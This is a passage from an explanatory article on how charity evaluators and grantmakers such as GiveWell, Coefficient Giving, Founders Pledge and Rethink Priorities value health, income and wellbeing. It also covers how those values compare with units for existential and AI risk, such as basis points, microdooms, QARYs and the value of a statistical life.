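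In 2020, GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how to value lives at different ages. Its current age curve gives 60% weight to their answers, 30% to years of life lost (partly as a stand-in for the African survey) and 10% to the views of one staff member near the staff median. Rich donors therefore largely determine how much a newborn counts relative to a five-year-old. The survey of poor people has more influence on how much a life counts relative to income.

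GiveWell calls the resulting weights unsatisfactory, the product of "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". It last updated its account of the weights in July 2025 and appears not to have revised them in 2026, though IDinsight reports that it is preparing to collect more data. In early 2025, GiveWell estimated a 15% chance that a new full survey, if it funded one, would lead to a shift of more than half in the ratio between the value of averting a young child's death and that of doubling someone's income.

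Such a shift would change which programmes get money. GiveWell calculates that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, the score of a programme to raise incomes would rise from 6 to 12. The score of a life-saving programme would rise from 10 to 12, because children who survive in better health earn more as adults.

These scores are multiples of a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. GiveWell's bar has been 6 times the benchmark since May 2026, down from 8 times earlier in the year. The benchmark produces about 0.003 units per dollar, so a programme at the bar produces one unit for roughly $55. To meet the bar, a programme with no other benefits would have to avert a YLD for about $130, or a five-year-old's death for about $7,400. GiveWell warns against taking its estimates literally and also considers other evidence, such as an organisation's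 track record.

### Coefficient Giving's dollars per healthy year

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, does count in DALYs. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes its unit, the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The method assumes that a 1% rise in income is equally valuable to everyone, so the value of a rise is

$50,000 × ln(new income / old income)

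A dollar for someone who earns $500 a year is therefore worth about 100 units.

Coefficient Giving values averting a DALY at 100,000 units, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000 for someone earning $50,000. Coefficient Giving's figure falls within that range, as did the $50,000 it used before 2021. GiveWell values a healthy year at 2.3 doublings of consumption, or 2.3 × ln 2 = 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, compared with Coefficient Giving's 2. Coefficient Giving therefore values health relative to income 25% more than GiveWell does, a small difference compared with the spread of the studies.

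Coefficient Giving normally pays no more for a healthy year than $100,000 divided by its bar. This limit was $50 at the earlier bar of 2,000x and rose to about $100 in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving lowered the bar to about 1,000x. The bar covers only its work on global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving decides separately how much to spend on the far future.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut mainly to an expected rise in giving by its main funder, Good Ventures, and by other donors. If more donors will soon compete for the same opportunities, a dollar saves more lives now than it will later. Charities also need time to grow before they can use larger sums. And Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has long preferred to spend faster.

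AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. The more likely and the nearer they think this is, the faster they want to spend a fixed budget. This reverses the postponement puzzle, in which a charity always did better by waiting. Coefficient Giving admits that the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. Reid's (2026) *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* nevertheless announced further commitments in November, for largely the same reasons, bringing the total for 2026–2028 to $4.5 billion.

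Coefficient Giving made a grant to a team that wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap, portable scanner for lead in paint. The scanner would do much good only if regulatory bodies validated its accuracy, regulators in countries with a serious lead-paint problem used it, and those regulators then got lead out of the paint on sale. To account for the chance of failure, Coefficient Giving estimated the probability of each step and multiplied its best guesses together. The expected result was a 0.16% cut in the global burden of lead, or about 23,000 healthy years, at a cost of about $15 each. At 100,000 units per healthy year, the benefit is worth 2.3 billion units, or about 6,500 for every dollar spent. The grant would still have cleared the 2,000x bar if the estimated benefit were three times too high.

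### How many DALYs is a child's death?

The cost of a healthy year also depends on how many years a funder counts for each death. In 2021 Coefficient Giving compared three figures for the death of a child under five from malaria. The GBD's reference life table gives more than 84 DALYs, and a Kenyan life table gives 68. GiveWell's weights at the time implied 51, because they valued an adult's death at 32 DALYs and a child's at 1.6 times that. Coefficient Giving had been using different methods for different grants, and decided to adopt the figures GiveWell's weights implied.

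Suppose a programme prevents such deaths for $6,000 each and does nothing else:

| Method | DALYs per death | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| GBD reference table | 84 | $71 |
| Kenyan life table | 68 | $88 |
| GiveWell's weights | 51 | $118 |

With a bar of $100, the programme passes under the first two methods and fails under the third. Coefficient Giving thought that even 68 might be too high, because the children an extra programme saves are probably poorer and less healthy than the average Kenyan child.

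### Where the two funders disagree

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving scored samples of each other's grants in 2022 and 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), in 2025 Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants only 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did, but it rated its own grants roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in 2022.

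The close agreement is partly a coincidence. GiveWell makes larger deductions for weak evidence, but it also counts later benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out, such as higher incomes for healthier children. These differences roughly cancel out on GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-studied services like bed nets. Many of Coefficient Giving's grants support research or policy change, and estimates for those depend on guesses about how likely a project is to succeed and how long its effects will last. Different researchers looked at different grants each time, so nobody can say exactly what caused the threefold gap, but it is far larger than the 25% disagreement about the value of health. For grants like these, better disability weights would reduce the uncertainty much less than better evidence on how often such projects succeed. A threefold reduction would lower the lead scanner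 estimate from 6,500x to about 2,200x, just above the old bar.

Coefficient Giving now gives equal weight to both sets of researchers and assumes that its models produce cost-effectiveness estimates 1.6 times as high as GiveWell's, instead of 1.18 times. A grant that it estimates at $100 per healthy year would cost about $160 per healthy year in GiveWell's models. That is why its 1,000x bar corresponds to only about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, and why it expected more funding for GiveWell's recommendations to bring the two bars together. GiveWell puts less weight on these comparisons because estimates for speculative work are very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can determine precisely.

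### Income, autonomy, grief and life satisfaction

DALYs do not count income, so both funders add it separately. Other omissions are harder to correct. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* acknowledges that its weights leave out autonomy, which may be one of the main benefits of access to contraception. A physician commented on the post that parents may grieve for many years after losing a child. GiveWell replied that it does not model grief separately, but that survey respondents may have considered it and some in 2019 mentioned it.

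Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, uses four measures: lives saved, DALYs, income doublings and WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of about ten points, for one person for a year. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* explains how it converts between the measures. To convert income doublings into WELLBYs, it uses studies of cash transfers, which show how much a doubled income raises life satisfaction. To compare a doubled income with a life, it averages the weights of the two big funders, the views of people in extreme poverty, and a calculation of the happiness each produces. It then converts a life into DALYs.

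Founders Pledge prefers to measure wellbeing directly where the data exist. Its *Measuring health* compares disability weights with the drop in life satisfaction among Europeans who have various conditions, and finds that mental disorders seem to reduce satisfaction more than their weights suggest. The comparison covers only a few conditions, and few of the people its recommended charities serve live in Europe. But the finding is consistent with the weights being based on Global Burden of Disease (GBD) surveys, which focus on health rather than welfare.

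The choice of unit matters most for a charity such as StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy and saves few lives. In 2023 GiveWell estimated that StrongMinds produced 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 and insecticide-treated bed nets produced 70, about four times as many, even though WELLBYs count mental health fully.

The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, disputes GiveWell's approach. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes valuing both doubled consumption and a child's death in WELLBYs, including the effect of bereavement on the household, instead of combining the opinions of staff, donors and recipients. Its *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* also challenges the estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Making most of the paper's changes together lowers the estimated effects by 29%. If the same cut applied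 to GiveWell's WELLBY figure, the nets would still produce about 50 WELLBYs per $1,000, almost three times as many as StrongMinds.

A bigger source of disagreement is how many WELLBYs a saved life is worth. The usual calculation takes a person's life satisfaction, subtracts a neutral point (the level at which living is no better than not living), and multiplies the result by the years gained. A child who gains 60 years at a satisfaction of 4.5 gains 210 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 1, but only 90 if it is 3. The neutral point doesn't affect therapy's score, because therapy changes the satisfaction of people who are alive either way.

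## Comparing DALYs with the units used for existential risk and AI risk

Researchers can find and interview the people helped by charities that distribute bed nets or treat depression. A grant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, pays for a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened. People who make or study such grants have developed their own units, and comparing those units with DALYs requires several assumptions that health economists do not need.

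### Basis points, microdooms and research years

One basis point is a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of existential catastrophe, such as a fall from 10% to 9.99%. In 2021 someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, how much people would pay for one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects the answers. A user called Linch said $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another, Khorton, said $3.5 billion, reasoning that a basis point saves 700,000 of 7 billion living people in expectation, at $5,000 each. NunoSempere's own answer was more than $70 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point.

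NunoSempere thinks people confuse what a basis point of risk reduction is worth with what they should pay for it. He once valued good headphones at $6,000 or more, but he would be foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500. If funders spent all their money and eliminated the risk, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point, so he thinks they should be eager to buy at that price. His upper limit is about $3 billion per basis point, based on an imagined case in which tens of millions of people work for decades to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero.

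A microdoom is one chance in a million, a hundredth of a basis point, and suits smaller things such as one person's career. A set of simple models from 2023 used microdooms to estimate what one more AI safety worker achieves, assuming that AI poses an existential risk above 20%. In one of them, a field of n workers lowers the risk by roughly

0.2 × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

A field of 100,000 people would therefore reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, with each worker contributing less than the one before. With 350 people already in the field, the next one averts 49 microdooms. A linear version assumes that growth to 10,000 workers reduces the risk by 10 points, which gives 10 microdooms per worker. Both figures come from dividing a guess about the whole field's effect among its members. If those 10,000 workers reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, the linear estimate would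 drop to 0.1 microdooms per worker.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, uses the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a unit less directly tied to catastrophe. Its models multiply a year's work by weights for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. A research scientist of ability 1 who works on adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems reliable when someone tries to fool them) produces one QARY a year. Work by politicians and lobbyists produces no QARYs. The models discount later research by 20% a year, so one year of research now counts as much as six years of research done eight years from now. In these models, $50,000 of undergraduate stipends produces 17 QARYs, and a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 150.

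The Center decided against using basis points because they would require strong assumptions about how research changes the outcome. A rough calculation supports its caution. If a QARY averts one microdoom, the rate implied by 10 microdooms over a ten-year career, then the conference social averted 1.5 basis points for $5,200. That is more than a thousand times cheaper than NunoSempere's $5.4 million. Either the event led to much less research than modeled, or a QARY averts much less than a microdoom.

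### From basis points to DALYs

The following conversion is only an illustration. Suppose that the 8.2 billion people now alive have about 40 healthy years left each, and that an existential catastrophe would kill them all at once. Averting one basis point of risk is then worth, in expectation,

8.2 billion × 40 × 0.0001 = 32.8 million DALYs

At $100 per DALY, roughly Coefficient Giving's limit for health grants, averting 33 million DALYs is worth $3.3 billion. A microdoom is worth 328,000 DALYs, or $33 million.

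The cost per DALY depends on how much risk reduction the money buys. For a grant of $100 million:

| Risk reduction | DALYs averted | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 328 million | $0.30 |
| 1 basis point | 32.8 million | $3 |
| 0.1 basis points | 3.28 million | $30 |
| 0.01 basis points (1 microdoom) | 328,000 | $305 |

The cost per basis point matters far more than any other input in the illustration. Assuming 30 or 50 healthy years instead of 40 changes the DALYs by a quarter, and discounting those years at 3% cuts the total by about two-fifths. By contrast, NunoSempere's estimate for technical AI safety research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a 700-fold range. He gets this range by assuming that a community of 300 to 10,000 people has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%.

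At those prices a DALY costs between 5 cents and $38, so even the top of the range is below a $100 limit without counting people not yet born. But the range includes only positive effects, and a cost per DALY can't be calculated for a project that may have raised the risk. NunoSempere warns that the community may have done net harm, because people close to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success drew in less scrupulous competitors.

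### People who do not exist yet

DALY tables count only losses to people who exist. They include the remaining years of someone who dies at 38, but not the life of someone who is never born because humanity died out first. Some philosophers think this is right, since someone who never exists can't be harmed. On their view, a basis point of extinction risk is worth only the 33 million DALYs above. Others hold that a good life adds to the value of the world whoever lives it, so the loss from extinction also includes all the healthy years that later generations would have had.

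If future people count in full, the value of reducing risk depends mostly on the time horizon. A population of 8.2 billion that lasts another 1,000 years would live 8.2 trillion years, so reducing the risk by one basis point would be worth 820 million DALYs, 25 times the figure for living people. Over a million years, it would be worth 820 billion. Cotra's figure of $20 billion per basis point works out to $610 per DALY if only living people count, and about $24 on the 1,000-year horizon.

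An analyst who applies the usual discount rate of 3% a year gives the far future almost no weight, perhaps without noticing. At that rate, a healthy year 500 years away counts as about one three-millionth of a healthy year now. Even if 8.2 billion people went on living forever, the discounted total would be 8.2 billion / 0.03 = 273 billion healthy years, less than the 328 billion undiscounted healthy years that people alive today have left.

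A much lower rate can stand for the chance that humanity dies out anyway, the one ground for discounting that Anand and Hanson accepted. If N people live at any time, a year of life is worth X dollars and the yearly rate is d, a basis point is worth

0.0001 × N × X / d

With 7 billion people, $5,000 a year and a rate of 5%, this gives the $70 billion in NunoSempere's 2021 answer. With 10 billion people and $10,000 a year, it gives $333 billion at 3% and $100 trillion at 0.01%. Reducing risk this century is therefore worth most to people who think later centuries will be safe. If extinction risk stayed at 1% a year, humanity could expect to survive only about another hundred years.

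A risk reduction may also be temporary. If a project only postpones a catastrophe by 20 years, it gives each of 8.2 billion people 20 more years of life, so a basis point of risk reduction is worth 16 million DALYs, half the original figure.

Measuring projects in microdooms avoids part of this dispute. Two people who expect 10^20 and 10^40 future lives can still agree that one project averts more microdooms than another, provided they agree on how long the dangerous period will last. They cannot use microdooms to compare either project with bed nets. DALYs allow that comparison, but the DALY scale has no value below death, so estimates in DALYs count every extra year of human history as a gain, even if the future is full of suffering.

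### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk on one scale, the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000. Users enter a range of values for each input, such as a project's cost, its chance of success and the yearly risk of extinction in different eras. The tool calculates the result for 150,000 random combinations of these values. For existential risk, it also randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, then counts the years of human life gained or lost. By default, the count ends after 1,000 years and includes only human life on Earth. For animals, the tool adjusts the benefit for the probability that the species is sentient and for its capacity for welfare.

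One user's run at the default settings in 2023 gave these results:

| Project | Average DALYs per $1,000 | Range | Simulations with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 | None |
| Health project at GiveWell's bar | 21 | 11 to 42 | None |
| Campaigns for farmed chickens | 719 | 95% below 2,100 | 19% |
| Portfolio of projects against biological risks | 132 | Almost all zero | Over 99.9% |
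| AI alignment project costing $8 billion or more | 154 | Almost all zero | Over 99.6% |

The averages for existential risk depend mostly on a small share of the simulations. Without the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes, the AI project's average falls from 154 to 27, and without the most extreme 1%, it falls to zero. The default settings give the AI project a 30% chance of making things worse if it has any effect. When the same user applied the tool's risk-aversion formulas, the project's score ranged from −56 to 154.

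Rethink Priorities reports that with longer horizons, the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and settles only after billions of simulations. The average depends mostly on two inputs, the time until extinction and the speed at which humanity spreads through space, and nobody has good evidence about either. The tool also draws each input independently, but if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would have expanded fastest, the expected value of reducing existential risk could be hugely negative.

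In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' model, one reader thought the default time horizon of 1,000 years was far too short for anyone who cares about the long-term future and several times too long for everyone else. Another thought the model would undervalue work on the far future by a factor of more than 10^20. Rethink Priorities staff called 1,000 years a compromise and advised "very little trust in the default parameters". They had hoped to supply authoritative numbers but could not agree on any. Another problem is that the model counts a thousand years of consequences for existential risk projects but ignores the effects of health projects on later generations.

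In a talk on this research, Rethink Priorities explained that "1 DALY for $1000" can mean a DALY averted or the equivalent of saving someone's life for a year. This is looser than the definition in the Global Burden of Disease study, whose weights measure health. One reader pointed out that pain relief for someone dying of cancer may hardly change the disability weight, although it greatly improves the person's last weeks. The same reader doubted that anyone could coherently express a hen's welfare in DALYs. The objection is strong for animals and for mental suffering, but it matters less for extinction, where nearly all the DALYs are whole years of life and the disability weights barely affect the total.

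### Jones and the value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death averted. US agencies set it at about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the VSL to AI risk. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

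Jones's baseline case is a 1% existential risk ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, in which optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce. None of the simulations counted future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises optimal spending in the baseline case to 29.5% of GDP.

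The baseline result in this March 2025 version is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at the $7.5 million that Jones assigns to a life ten years later. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the benefit tenfold relative to the cost. In a simple per-person calculation, the first dollar spent returns about 30 cents. At a risk of 5% it would return about $1.50, and Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending at least 1% of GDP can therefore still be justified without counting future generations, but this seems to require a risk of several per cent.

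In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that a planner who shared the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, one of the AI researchers least worried about extinction, would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. This figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, and no one is offering to do that.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) looks at what the United States has paid to prevent a catastrophe. She estimates that about $3 billion spent on asteroid defence reduced the risk of a country-destroying impact by 12 in a million over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure. The value may be lower because people don't regard extinction as the sum of 8 billion separate deaths, or because they are bad at judging tiny probabilities.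 Countries can also leave the spending to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back also gives up income.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) presented Jones's results to the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. A commenter objected that good charities save a life for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the VSL, so the same money would save far more people, and with near-certainty, if it went to global health. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who routinely use the VSL and count only their own citizens.

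At $10 million per life, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to the United States alone, about a hundred times the $3.3 billion it is worth to the whole world at $100 per DALY. Both figures are right, but for different decisions. A government can use the larger one to decide whether to spend on AI safety or leave the money with taxpayers, while a donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets needs the smaller one.

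In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis for governments. They argue that it already supports spending much more to reduce the risk of catastrophes, but that appealing to the vast number of future people would justify sacrifices by the present generation too extreme for any democratic government to adopt as policy.

### Refusing a common unit

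Coefficient Giving does not measure its health and existential risk grants on the same scale. Instead, it divides its money among several moral outlooks it finds plausible and looks for the best grants within each, an approach it calls worldview diversification.

There is a good practical case for keeping the units separate. A malaria programme can count deaths and correct its estimates, but nobody will ever observe whether a grant changed the risk of extinction by a basis point. An error of a factor of a thousand could go uncorrected indefinitely. Even in a field with plenty of data, a hundredfold error in the cost of deworming went uncorrected for five years. On a common scale, the project with the most inflated guess would get the whole budget. The moral disagreement about future people would remain even with perfect data.

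The usual reply is that a funder who splits a budget between the two causes has compared them anyway. Suppose it funds health projects up to $100 per DALY and existential risk projects up to $1 billion per basis point. At the margin, it is treating a basis point as worth 10 million DALYs, less than a third of the 33 million obtained by counting only people now alive. It may think its risk estimates are three times too optimistic, or it may never have done the calculation. Rethink Priorities argues more generally that every allocator relies on moral assumptions, and that people who leave them unstated cannot apply them consistently or let others challenge them.

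The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but the implied rate need not reflect a judgement about value. If a funder fixes the shares in advance to be fair to each outlook, the rate changes whenever a good project appears on one side, even if nobody's view of future people has changed.

Rethink Priorities no longer relies on a single total. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, estimates the effects of each charitable fund in outcome measures that suit its cause. It sorts these effects into six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and evaluates them under eight attitudes to risk. It then applies moral weights separately for each of 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Staff acknowledge that any meaningful weight on the last period makes the scores of existential risk funds very large, so the final split depends heavily on the credence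 given to each worldview.
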